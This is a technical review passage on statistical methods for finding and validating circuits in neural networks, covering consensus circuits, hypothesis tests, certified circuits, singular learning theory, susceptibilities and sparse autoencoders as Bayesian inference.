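A consensus across threshold settings adds information only if the settings are not nested. With thresholds of (0.6, 0.95), (0.8, 0.98) and (0.9, 0.99), each setting keeps everything the previous one keeps, so the edges common to all three are just those of the strictest setting, (0.6, 0.95). This happened on all 70 test prompts. A pair such as (0.6, 0.99) and (0.9, 0.95) avoids the problem because one setting is strict about nodes and the other about edges.

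Parekh tested nine non-nested settings on 50 short factual prompts for Gemma-2-2B and 20 for Llama-3.2-1B. The consensus circuits were about 40 times smaller than the union of all settings, but retained 81% of the graph's total influence in Gemma and 89% in Llama, where total influence is the sum of the absolute edge weights. They retained more influence than an equal number of random edges from the union on 37 of the 50 Gemma prompts and all 20 Llama prompts. The other 13 Gemma prompts are hard to reconcile with that definition, because a random fortieth of the union's edges should carry about a fortieth of its total weight on average, far less than 81%. The comparison may have used a different calculation, so these figures are weaker evidence than the patching test.

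For that test, Parekh copied the activations of the consensus nodes from a prompt with a different answer, and measured how far the logits moved towards that answer. Over 20 prompts, the logits moved by an average of 19.4 for the consensus nodes, 6.8 for the same number of random nodes, and 34.2 for all nodes in the union. This is good evidence that the consensus nodes matter as a group, but it is not evidence that $s(e)$ measures the importance of single edges. The rank correlation between stability and an approximate ablation effect was only 0.29.

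CIRCUS adapts stability selection, a statistical method that repeats variable selection on random subsets of the data. The method limits false discoveries under certain assumptions. Parekh acknowledges that a fixed list of thresholds doesn't meet those assumptions, and that $s(e)$ is a conditional frequency rather than a posterior probability.

An edge's stability is the fraction of settings in which it survives. This depends on which settings the researcher chooses, so it isn't the probability that the edge belongs to the mechanism. For example, an edge that survives in 9 of 10 settings has a stability of 0.9. If the researcher adds ten stricter settings and the edge fails in all of them, its stability falls to 0.45, although the network hasn't changed. An error in the attribution graph would also carry over to every setting, so a spurious edge could have a stability of 1.

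To convert survival into a probability, a researcher would need to know how often true and false edges survive. Suppose that 2% of edges belong to the mechanism, and that 90% of these survive in at least nine settings. If 5% of the other edges do so too, the probability that a surviving edge belongs to the mechanism is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.02}{0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.98} \approx 0.27$$

Estimating these rates requires networks whose mechanism is already known.

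### Testing a circuit against a null hypothesis

Researchers can also start with a finished circuit and test whether it has the properties they claim for it. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) defines three strict tests, each with a null hypothesis that researchers reject if the data would be improbable under it.

To test whether the circuit preserves the behaviour, let $s_C$ and $s_M$ be the task scores of the circuit and the full network on a random prompt. The null hypothesis is that each outperforms the other about equally often:

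$$\left|P(s_C > s_M) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| < 0.1$$

The null hypothesis for localisation is that removing the circuit leaves a network whose score is statistically independent of the original network's score. If the two scores are still related, some task information remains outside the circuit.

The minimality test looks for unnecessary edges. For an edge $e$ in the circuit, let $\delta_e$ be the average change in score when the researchers remove it. They compare this with $\delta_{\text{ref}}$, which they obtain by adding a random path to the circuit and then removing one of the new edges. The null hypothesis is that

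$$P(\delta_e > \delta_{\text{ref}}) > 0.9$$

Rejecting the null hypothesis means that the edge $e$ matters too little to belong in a minimal circuit. The test assumes that random paths are irrelevant, and it corrects for the number of edges tested.

Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from transformers compiled from known programs, and researchers had found the other four in trained models.

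| Circuit | Preserves the behaviour | Localised | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a sequence (compiled) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Counting a token's share (compiled) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect objects | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Year completion | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The Python documentation circuit's passing result is doubtful because, according to the paper's appendix, fewer than half of the circuit's edges matter more than the reference edges. The researchers could remove about half of the edges in the year-completion circuit, and about 20% of those in the indirect-object circuit, without reducing faithfulness.

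The first test measures how often a circuit outperforms the network, not by how much, so a failure doesn't show how unfaithful the circuit is. The indirect-object circuit failed because it outperformed GPT-2 small on only 24% of prompts. A circuit that always scored 0.001 below the network would also fail, while one that scored far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest would pass.

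A pass is also weak evidence, because all three null hypotheses assume that the circuit has the desired property, and a small sample may be too little data to reject that assumption. If a circuit outperforms the network on 7 of 20 prompts, it passes the first test, since a true rate of 40% would produce 7 or fewer wins about 42% of the time. The same 35% win rate over 2,000 prompts would be a clear failure. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their tests miss a real defect. The induction circuit's p-value of 0.669 on the localisation test means that if the two scores were independent, at least this much dependence would appear in the data about 67% of the time, not that the circuit has a 67% probability of being localised.

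Two further tests reverse the burden of proof by taking as their null hypothesis that the circuit is no better than most random circuits, so a circuit passes only if the data support it. The indirect-object and year-completion circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of GPT-2 small. For both tasks, however, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the entire model when the researchers replaced activations with values from corrupted prompts, but not when they replaced them with zeros. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to assess it.

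### Guarantees when the dataset changes

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, prove limits on how much a change in the dataset can affect a circuit. Their method works with any discovery algorithm. It deletes each example independently with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, runs the algorithm on the examples that remain, and repeats this 1,000 times. Let $p_u$ be the probability that the algorithm includes component $u$ after a random deletion. For a threshold $\tau$, which now stands for a required level of agreement, the method returns

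- "in" if $p_u > \tau$,
- "out" if $1 - p_u > \tau$,
- no decision otherwise.

The certified circuit contains only the components marked "in". The paper describes $\tau$ as an amount of "posterior mass", but $p_u$ is a frequency over random deletions and uses no prior or likelihood.

The guarantee follows from a short argument. A changed example can affect a run only if it escapes deletion. If someone adds, removes or replaces $r$ examples, a run deletes all of them with probability $p_{\text{del}}^r$ and then gives the same result as before. The change can therefore shift $p_u$ by at most $1 - p_{\text{del}}^r$. A component that started above $\tau$ remains in the majority of runs as long as $r$ is no larger than

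$$\left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1.5-\tau)}{\ln p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. In the image experiments, $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, so the guarantee covers one changed image out of 50.

According to the paper's theorem, the decision about a certified component won't change. The proof supports a slightly weaker claim, that the component can't switch from "in" to "out" but can become undecided. In the image experiments, one changed image could lower $p_u$ from just above 0.95 to about 0.55. Most runs would still include the component, but the method would no longer return a decision about it.

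On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, Anani and colleagues used 100 prompts, $p_{\text{del}} = 0.95$ and $\tau = 0.9$, which covers nine changes. The certified circuit had 12.9% of the network's edges, compared with 30% for the ordinary EAP-IG circuit, and both were 100% accurate on new prompts. Other language experiments used $p_{\text{del}} = 0.99$, with reported guarantees for up to 59 changes. At that deletion rate, each run keeps one prompt on average, and 37% of runs keep none. An edge could reach the required agreement of at least 0.85 only if the empty runs also counted in its favour, so these guarantees depend on how the software handles an empty dataset.

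The certified circuits' accuracy on images also does not establish that they describe how the network behaves. On a collection of photographs chosen to fool image classifiers, the circuits scored 94% and the full network only 7%. However, the researchers tested the circuit for each class only on images of that class, so a circuit that favoured its own class on every image would score well. The guarantee does not rule out such a circuit, because it concerns only whether the discovery algorithm would make the same choices on a slightly different dataset.

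### Guarantees over a region of inputs

Hadad and colleagues require a circuit's output to stay within a fixed tolerance of the network's output throughout a region around some test images. To check this, they join the circuit and the network into one larger network with a shared input, then use verification software to bound the difference between the two outputs. A second guarantee requires the circuit to stay within the tolerance when the ablated components are replaced with any set of values that the network could produce for them from inputs in a chosen region.

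On four image benchmarks, the researchers compared certified circuits with circuits checked only on sample inputs. Between 9.5% and 46.5% of the sample-checked circuits met the first guarantee. Certified circuits were slightly larger. For handwritten digits, they averaged 15.8 neurons instead of 12.6, and finding one took about ten minutes instead of a third of a second. Between 33% and 63% of circuits found with zero or average replacement values met the second guarantee.

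Under certain conditions on the two regions, a circuit that satisfies both guarantees stays faithful when the researcher adds components. Deleting components one at a time then produces a circuit with no smaller faithful circuit inside it. This rules out the failure in the earlier exclusive-or example, where the search stopped at three components although one of them was enough. A smaller faithful circuit may still exist elsewhere in the network. The method currently works only on small image models, because verification software can't handle large language models.

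### How these results differ from a posterior

| Method | What the researcher chooses or assumes | What the method reports |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | A discovery algorithm and a representative sample of prompts | How much the circuit varies between samples |
| CIRCUS | A list of thresholds and an accurate attribution graph | The share of settings that keep an edge |
| Hypothesis tests | A null hypothesis and often a set of random circuits | Whether the data contradict the null hypothesis |
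| Certified Circuits | A discovery algorithm, a deletion rate and a level of agreement | Which choices survive a given number of changes to the dataset |
| Verification | A region and a tolerance | A proof that the circuit matches the network there |
| Posterior over masks | A prior, a loss and its weight $\beta$ | A probability for every mask |

In the earlier three-component network, which needs C and at least one of A and B, the other methods can find the circuit BC and miss AC, which also works. An algorithm that starts with all three components and always tries to delete A first will return BC. With enough prompts, it will do so for every bootstrap sample, so B's frequency is 1 and A's is 0. Certified Circuits would mark B as "in" and A as "out". BC would also pass the three strict tests, because it performs as well as the network, the network can only guess without it, and it has no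 unnecessary part. If the network's outputs don't depend on whether A is present, verification could prove that BC matches the network exactly.

All of these results would be correct, but none would show that AC works just as well. The generalised posterior with a uniform prior gives A and B equal inclusion probabilities and shows that at least one of them has to stay. Running the algorithm in a different order would also find AC, but only if the researcher thought to try it.

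The posterior probabilities depend on the prior and $\beta$, which the other methods don't need, and on the prompts used to measure the loss. If the loss is only an average over those prompts, a single posterior doesn't show how much its probabilities would vary with the dataset. Recomputing the posterior on bootstrap samples of the prompts would show this.

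## Posteriors over a network's weights

Small changes to the weights disturb a network more gently than a mask, which switches whole components on or off. Some of these changes leave the network's predictions intact because other weights compensate or because the changed weights hardly matter. *Patterning* (2026) explains that neural networks are singular because many different settings of their weights can produce the same function. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory covers Bayesian inference in such models. Some researchers now spread probability over the weights near those of a trained network, hoping that the pattern of harmless and harmful changes will reveal which components work together.

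### The local posterior

A distribution over all possible weights would be too hard to sample, and researchers usually want to understand one particular network. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, therefore use a distribution concentrated around the trained weights $w^*$:

$$p(w) \propto \exp\!\Big(-n\beta L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|w-w^*\|^2\Big)$$

Here $L_n(w)$ is the average loss on $n$ training examples. As in the posterior over masks, $\beta$ sets the influence of the loss. The second term favours weights close to $w^*$, and a larger $\gamma$ keeps them closer.

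This is a generalised posterior with a Gaussian prior centred on $w^*$. It differs from an ordinary posterior because training has already fitted $w^*$ to the data, and because $\beta$ is usually well below 1.

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) draws approximate samples from it. The sampler starts at $w^*$ and repeats the step

$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\eta}{2}\Big[n\beta\,\nabla L_B(w) + \gamma\,(w-w^*)\Big] + \sqrt{\eta}\;\xi$$

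where $L_B$ is the average loss on a small random batch, $\eta$ is the step size and $\xi$ is random noise with variance 1. The gradient lowers the loss, the $\gamma$ term pulls the weights back towards $w^*$, and the noise stops them from settling at the minimum. After an initial period, the weights along the way serve as draws. Each step costs about as much as a step of ordinary training.

Every draw is a complete set of weights, so researchers have to infer circuits from how the loss varies across draws.

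### How flatness lowers the learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient measures how fast the set of good weights shrinks as the tolerance for error becomes stricter. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of weights near $w^*$ whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. For small $\varepsilon$, and leaving aside a logarithmic factor that sometimes appears,

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

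and the exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient.

For a model with a single weight $w$ and loss $w^2$, the loss stays below $\varepsilon$ as long as $|w| < \varepsilon^{1/2}$, so $V = 2\varepsilon^{1/2}$ and $\lambda = 1/2$. With the loss $w^4$, the condition is $|w| < \varepsilon^{1/4}$, so $\lambda = 1/4$. When $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the weight can move by 0.01 in the first case and by 0.1 in the second. A weight that has no effect on the loss contributes nothing to $\lambda$. Weights can also compensate for each other. The loss $(u-v)^2$ has two weights, but $\lambda$ is only 1/2 because raising both by the same amount does not change the loss.

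Lau and colleagues estimate the coefficient from the average loss of the draws:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[L_n(w)\big] - L_n(w^*)\Big), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\ln n}$$

Without the $\gamma$ term, the average of $w^2$ under the first loss is $1/(2n\beta)$ and the average of $w^4$ under the second is $1/(4n\beta)$. The estimator therefore returns exactly 1/2 and 1/4.

The coefficient $\lambda$ matters for Bayesian inference because the posterior probability near a minimum is roughly proportional to $e^{-nL}\,n^{-\lambda}$. Suppose a model has two minima where it fits 10,000 examples perfectly, and the loss at distance $w$ is $w^2$ around one and $w^4$ around the other. With a uniform prior and $\beta = 1$, the flatter minimum would receive about ten times as much probability.

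### Susceptibilities

A learning coefficient for one attention head indicates how tightly the data constrain its weights, but not which data do so. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, address this by asking how the posterior would respond if the training data changed slightly. They mix a small share $h$ of a second dataset, such as computer code, into the original data. The quantity they follow is $\phi_C$, the increase in the overall loss when only the weights of component $C$ vary. The susceptibility of the component is the rate at which the posterior average of $\phi_C$ changes:

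$$\chi_C = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{d}{dh}\,\mathbb{E}_h[\phi_C]\Big|_{h=0} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi_C,\; L' - L\big)$$

where $L$ is the loss on the original data and $L'$ the loss on the second dataset.

The covariance appears because adding the new data multiplies the probability of each setting of the weights by $\exp(-n\beta h(L'-L))$, up to a constant. Settings that perform badly on the new data become less probable, which shifts the average of $\phi_C$. Draws from the original posterior are enough to estimate the covariance, so the network doesn't need retraining.

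The second dataset can be as small as one token in one context, and the loss on that token, $\ell$, then replaces $L'$. Suppose three draws of a head's weights raise the overall loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and raise the loss on the token "Mary" by 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. Subtracting the overall increases from the increases on "Mary" gives 0, 0.2 and 0.4. The covariance of these differences with the overall loss is 0.013, so the susceptibility is −0.013. It is negative because changes to this head that raise the overall loss tend to raise the loss on "Mary" even more.

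Baker and colleagues subtract each head's average over all tokens, then interpret a negative value as a sign that the head supports the token and a positive value as a sign that the head suppresses it.

The results for many tokens and heads form a table with one row per token and one column per head. If the columns of two heads rise and fall together, the heads respond to the same data. Principal component analysis finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in the table. Each pattern assigns a number to every head and a score to every token. Heads whose numbers have the same sign form a group, and the tokens with extreme scores suggest what the group does.

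### Groups of heads and clusters of tokens

Baker and colleagues applied this to a transformer with 3 million parameters, two layers of eight heads and no MLPs. They analysed each layer separately, using 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets.

The first pattern accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. It was nearly the same for all heads and mostly separated the beginnings of words from their endings. Part of it may come from the estimator, because in practice the researchers average $\ell - L$ over draws in which the whole network varies, which adds the same profile of tokens to every head's column.

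The second pattern accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but the five heads with positive numbers were the same five that earlier researchers had assigned to the model's induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. The other 11 heads had negative numbers. The result was the same in four models trained from different random starts. Since there are 127 ways to divide eight heads into two groups, a match in both layers is unlikely to be a coincidence. The third pattern was less clear. Its five positive heads included all three that earlier ablations had linked to closing brackets.

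Susceptibilities of single tokens hardly correlated with the change in loss from ablating the same heads, so they add information that ablation doesn't. However, they agree with earlier findings about groups of heads, not about individual effects.

The method is expensive because every head needs its own sampling run. The four small models together took about 50 hours on 16 A100 GPUs, or 200 GPU-hours per model. Baker and colleagues report that one checkpoint costs about $2,000 for Pythia-410M and about $5,000 for Pythia-1.4B, which have 384 heads each.

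Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, used the same kind of table to group tokens instead of heads. They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, linked each token to its 45 nearest neighbours, and found 510 clusters with few links to the outside. Asterisks used for multiplication fell into different clusters from those that mark italics, while "will", "must", "should" and "would" shared a cluster when they followed a subject.

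Of these clusters, 259 (50.8%) matched a sparse-autoencoder feature. The features came from a different model, Pythia-70M, and Gordon and colleagues caution against reading too much into the figure, because a token belongs to one cluster but usually activates several features. The match shows that both methods pick up similar patterns in text, but it provides little evidence about circuits, because the clusters contain tokens and the study didn't compare them with a known mechanism.

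Larger Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters, gave fewer clusters, between 241 and 358. The researchers suggest several possible reasons, including the difficulty of sampling so many weights. The runs used 16 to 40 H200 GPUs for up to five days.

### Comparison with a circuit in Pythia-1B

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tested whether the geometry of the weights agrees with a circuit found independently. The task was to close nested brackets of several types, which Pythia-1B does correctly about 60% of the time. They identified a circuit with 26 of the model's 144 heads and MLP layers, using only interventions on activations. They then measured the geometry around each component's weights at 154 points during training.

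One of their measures, the average curvature, describes how fast the network's predictions change as a component's weights move in random directions. Another, a version of the learning coefficient, is roughly the number of directions in which the data constrain the weights. They compared both with the effect of setting the component's output to zero.

| Comparison | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Learning coefficient and ablation effect, all components of the final network | 0.64 |
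| The same comparison on brackets in natural text | 0.16 |
| Changes in curvature and in the same component's ablation effect during training | 0.51 |
| Changes in curvature and in the model's median ablation effect | 0.50 |
| Changes in the count of constrained directions and in ablation effect, outside the circuit | 0.47 |
| The same comparison inside the circuit | 0.09 |

The figures for changes are medians over components, after correcting for overall trends such as the falling loss. The first row is encouraging, but the third and fourth are almost equal, so a component's curvature follows the general course of training about as well as it follows the component's own role. The count of constrained directions is more specific to each component, but it works worst for the 26 components of the circuit. Ji and colleagues explain that these components become more important by having larger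 effects along directions the data already constrain, which doesn't change the count.

Another measure describes how the predictions respond when a component's output becomes slightly larger or smaller. Its correlation with ablation was 0.97 for changes. But changing the output is already a small intervention on an activation, so this agreement is weaker evidence for a link between weights and circuits.

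### Sampler error and localisation

Ji and colleagues also found that SGLD with standard settings moves each weight by several times its typical size and changes the model's predictions, so the draws describe networks quite unlike the trained one. But increasing $\gamma$ until the predictions stay the same makes the draws reflect almost nothing except the prior.

The one-weight example shows why. With $\gamma = 300$, which Baker and colleagues used, a weight that the data leave free varies with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{300} \approx 0.058$. If a typical weight were 0.02, this would be nearly three times its size. Limiting the movement to 0.001 would require $\gamma = 1{,}000{,}000$. But for the loss $w^2$, the estimator returns

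$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n\beta}{2n\beta + \gamma}$$

When the true coefficient is 0.5 and $n\beta = 30$, also their setting, this is 0.08 for the smaller $\gamma$ and 0.00003 for the larger. Setting $n\beta = 30$ gives the training data only as much influence as 30 tokens would have in an ordinary posterior. Gordon and colleagues used $n\beta = 3$ for Pythia-14M.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of these settings is poorly understood and that sampling quality is their main limitation. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) reports that SGLD had to be tuned for numerical stability, with a different $\gamma$ and step size in each of two experiments.

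To avoid the problem, Ji and colleagues accepted only draws that nearly preserved the model's predictions. Within that region the loss was almost exactly quadratic, and higher-order terms typically changed the estimate by about 0.03%. The estimate therefore depended almost entirely on ordinary curvature, and the distinction between losses like $w^2$ and $w^4$ made almost no difference. The estimate also grew about fourfold for each tenfold increase in the weight of the data relative to the prior, so the measurements did not give a single learning coefficient for each component.

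Lau and colleagues did, however, find their estimator accurate in networks with up to 100 million parameters where theory gives the correct value, although those networks contained only linear layers. A susceptibility is also well defined at any $\gamma$, so it can be useful without approximating a limit, provided that the settings are reported with it. The second pattern matched the induction circuit in all four small models despite imperfect sampling. When Gordon and colleagues recomputed the susceptibilities in larger models, the clusters from Pythia-14M were still much better separated than random sets of tokens.

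### Structural Bayesianism

Murfet and Troiani (2026), in *Programs as Singularities*, offer a theoretical reason to expect the geometry to reflect an algorithm. Their position, structural Bayesianism, is that a posterior can distinguish between programs that compute the same function in different ways, and can favour some of them. They develop it for Turing machines, which are simple idealised computers that follow a table of rules. The argument has four premises:

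1. Programs can be points in a continuous space. Murfet and Troiani let a simulator misread each entry in a machine's rule table with some probability, and treat these probabilities as parameters. They construct such a space for one type of simulator, a fixed number of steps and a finite set of inputs.
2. If two programs fit the data equally well, the one with the lower learning coefficient receives a growing share of the posterior as data accumulate. This follows from a theorem of Watanabe's that covers many singular models under technical conditions. With limited data, terms that the theorem leaves out may matter too.
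3. The geometry around a program depends on which misreadings would change its output. Murfet and Troiani prove this for their noisy Turing machines.
4. The pattern of harmful misreadings reflects the program's internal structure. They support this with examples, because no general definition of internal structure exists for a theorem to use.

For the third premise, let $H$ be the average squared probability of a wrong answer, and let $g_i(x)$ count the ways in which a single misreading of type $i$ causes a wrong answer on input $x$. The curvature at a correct program is

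$$\frac{\partial^2 H}{\partial w_i\,\partial w_j} = 2\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[g_i(x)\,g_j(x)\big]$$

Suppose a program handles two kinds of input in separate branches. A misreading in one branch can't affect inputs that go to the other, so $g_i(x)\,g_j(x)$ is zero for every input when $i$ and $j$ belong to different branches. The table of curvatures therefore has a block of zeros that reflects the separation of the branches.

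Error correction is another example. If a program still gives the right answer after any $C$ misreadings of $d$ permitted types, its learning coefficient is at most $d/(2(C+1))$, compared with a general limit of $d/2$. The proof applies only to a restricted model in which no other types of misreading occur. Because it gives only an upper limit, it also doesn't establish that the posterior favours error-correcting programs. A program without error correction could have an equally low coefficient.

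The most detailed example is a machine that checks whether a string contains the letter A. When it runs for two steps on six short inputs, 30 types of misreading can occur, but the loss curves upwards in only four directions. One of these directions corresponds to misreading the rule that keeps the machine in its accepting state after it finds an A, which is an essential part of the program.

For neural networks, Murfet and Troiani present the conclusion only as a hypothesis. The second premise concerns the Bayesian posterior, but actual networks come from gradient descent, which might not reach solutions in the same proportions. The third and fourth premises depend on how the parameters relate to the steps of the program. Murfet and Troiani concede that a simulator with a look-up table for part of a program would hide that part's structure, and they expect most other ways of making programs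 continuous to lose the connection. Nobody has proved that a transformer's weights preserve it.

### From groups of heads to an algorithm

Even a correct grouping leaves most of a mechanism unexplained. In the induction circuit, some first-layer heads record which token came before each position, and second-layer heads use that record to find what to copy. The susceptibility table puts these heads on the same side of a pattern, but it contains no edges and doesn't show what information passes between the heads.

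Ji and colleagues needed other methods to describe their bracket circuit as an algorithm, including path patching and tests of what each component's output encodes. In one test, they removed the part of the activations that encodes which brackets are open. Accuracy fell from 61% to 15%, while removing random parts of the same size left it between 58% and 63%.

Different programs can also share part of their geometry. Murfet and Troiani compare two machines that use different rules to detect the letter A, and the curvature is identical for one type of misreading they share. Examining more directions might distinguish the machines, but a researcher would still need a way to infer the rules from the curvatures.

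Measuring components one at a time, whether by curvature or by ablation, can also miss interactions between them. The eight first-layer heads of Pythia-1B can partly replace each other on the bracket task. Changes in the sum of their curvatures correlated at 0.71 with changes in the sum of their separate ablation effects, but at only 0.03 with the effect of ablating all eight together. Measuring pairs of components could in principle reveal such interactions. When Ji and colleagues measured 43 pairs from the circuit, the correlation between these measurements and the pairs' joint ablation effects, beyond what curvature predicts, was between 0.14 and 0.16, compared with 0.05 for control pairs.

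## Sparse autoencoders as Bayesian inference about features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few learned features, which may be better units for a circuit than heads, neurons or single weights. SAEs come from sparse coding, an older probability model in which finding the features active on an input is Bayesian inference. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into learning the dictionary of feature directions and inferring which of them a given activation contains.

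### The sparse coding model

Sparse coding assumes that an activation vector $h$ arises as

$$h = Dz + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The columns $d_i$ of the dictionary $D$ are feature directions of length 1, and the code $z$ gives the strength of each feature. Like the error term in CircuitLasso, $\varepsilon$ stands for whatever the model leaves out, not noise in the network.

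The model also needs a prior for the code. A common choice is the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero:

$$p(z) = \prod_i \frac{1}{2b}\exp\!\left(-\frac{|z_i|}{b}\right)$$

By Bayes' rule, $p(z \mid h)$ is proportional to $p(h \mid z)\,p(z)$. Taking the negative logarithm, multiplying by $\sigma^2$ and dropping constants gives

$$\frac{1}{2}\|h - Dz\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma^2}{b}$$

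The most probable code minimises this expression. The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the L1 penalty, which many SAEs use in training. A larger $\lambda$ corresponds to more noise or to a prior more concentrated near zero.

Suppose the dictionary has two features, $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$, and the input is $h = (0.8, 0.6)$. The dot products of the input with the features are 0.8 and 1.0, so both features look active if we judge them separately. Minimising the objective with $\lambda = 0.1$ gives strengths of 0 and 0.9 instead. Setting the second feature to 0.9 leaves (0.08, 0.06) of the input unexplained. The dot product of this remainder with the first feature is 0.08, which is less than the penalty of 0.1, so activating the first feature would increase the objective.

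In this effect, called explaining away, evidence for one cause of an observation weakens the case for another. In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) give the example of someone who suspects a burglary when their alarm goes off, but thinks it less likely after hearing that a small earthquake has just shaken the area.

### Presence and strength

In the example, the input equals the second feature at full strength, but the inferred strength is 0.9. The L1 penalty that sets weak features to zero also shrinks the strong ones. A spike-and-slab prior separates the two by writing each strength as a product:

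$$z_i = s_i\,w_i, \qquad s_i \in \{0, 1\}, \qquad P(s_i = 1) = \pi, \qquad w_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \tau^2)$$

The "spike" variable $s_i$ determines whether the feature is present, and the "slab" variable $w_i$ determines how strong it is, so a researcher can expect features to be rare without expecting them to be weak when present. The posterior also gives $P(s_i = 1 \mid h)$, the probability that the feature is present given $h$.

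To see what this adds, fix every strength at 1 in the two-feature example, and let $\pi = 0.1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.1$. There are four possible codes:

| Features present | Squared error | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| First only | 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Second only | 0.0 | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| Both | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.0006 |

The most probable code again contains only the second feature, but the first still has an 11% chance of being present. The zero from the L1 objective does not indicate this probability. Under a Laplace prior the posterior is continuous, so the probability that a strength is exactly zero is zero, even when the most probable strength is zero.

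A dictionary of 16,384 features has $2^{16{,}384}$ combinations of spikes, so exact inference is as computationally infeasible as testing every mask. Approximations can still be useful. Bengio and colleagues report that image classifiers performed better with spike-and-slab codes than with ordinary sparse codes when there were about 500 labelled examples per class.

### Whether a penalty expresses a belief

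An L1 penalty can be derived from a Laplace prior, but people who use the penalty do not necessarily believe that feature activations follow a Laplace distribution. Bengio and colleagues note that other Bayesian interpretations are compatible with the same training objective. The Laplace prior is also implausible taken literally. A draw from it never contains an exact zero, so it implies that every feature is at least slightly active on every input, whereas people use SAEs because they expect most features to be absent from any given input.

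In practice, researchers often choose $\lambda$ to get a convenient number of active features or an acceptable reconstruction error. Many recent SAEs have no sparsity penalty. A Top-K SAE, for example, keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. One could interpret this as a prior that rules out codes with more than $k$ active features, but the SAE still returns a single code without probabilities. The Bayesian derivation therefore helps explain the objective, but minimising that objective does not compute a posterior.

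### An encoder that guesses in one step

Sparse coding solves a new optimisation problem for every input. An SAE replaces this with an encoder, which computes the code in one step, and a decoder, which reconstructs the activation:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = D z + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the encoder weights $W$, the dictionary $D$ and the two bias vectors together. The SAE performs amortised inference, which means it learns a general rule for estimating codes and applies it to every input. The amortisation gap is how much worse the estimate is than the best code for that input.

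The two-feature example shows why guessing is hard. The inputs (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, 0) have the same dot product with the first feature, 0.8. But the posterior probability that this feature is present is 0.11 for (0.8, 0.6) and 0.61 for (0.8, 0), where the second feature explains less of the input. An encoder can partly correct for this by learning weights that differ from the feature direction. With weights of $(1, -4/3)$, the first feature's unit would receive 0 from the second feature and 1 from the first.

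However, no choice of weights makes the correction exact. In *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) study a model in which each feature is either absent or present at a fixed strength. They prove that if a feature overlaps with another one and is not parallel to it, no function of a single weighted sum of the input equals the feature's posterior probability on every input. This is because the right correction depends on how likely the other feature is to be present, which changes from input to input. The proof covers ReLU encoders and JumpReLU, which passes on a value only if it exceeds a learned threshold. It doesn't cover Top-K SAEs, where whether a feature is kept depends on the values of all the others, and it doesn't show that the error is large.

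### Measuring the amortisation gap

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a related result without a prior. Suppose that at most $K$ of $N$ features are active at once and that the activations have $M$ dimensions, where $K \geq 2$ and $M < N$. If $M$ is at least about $K\ln(N/K)$, an optimiser can recover the codes under suitable conditions on the dictionary, by a standard result in compressed sensing. An SAE encoder can't recover all of them, because its $N$ outputs before the ReLU are linear functions of an $M$-dimensional vector and so can vary in only $M$ independent directions.

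To measure the gap, the researchers generated 8-dimensional data from 16 known features, with 3 active at a time. They compared an SAE, an SAE with an MLP encoder, full sparse coding, and a hybrid that kept the SAE's dictionary but optimised the code for each input. They scored each method by the correlation between true and inferred feature strengths, after matching the features one to one.

- When the methods received the true dictionary, the hybrid scored highest, and the MLP encoder scored nearly 10% higher than the ordinary one.
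- When they had to learn the dictionary as well, full sparse coding scored more than 10% higher than the other three, which were close together.

Optimising the codes therefore helped a great deal with a correct dictionary but hardly at all with the SAE's own. Vafaii and colleagues cite later experiments by another group in which better inference on an SAE's dictionary also failed to close the gap in feature recovery. Inferring the codes and learning the dictionary also affect each other during training, because training updates the dictionary using the inferred codes.

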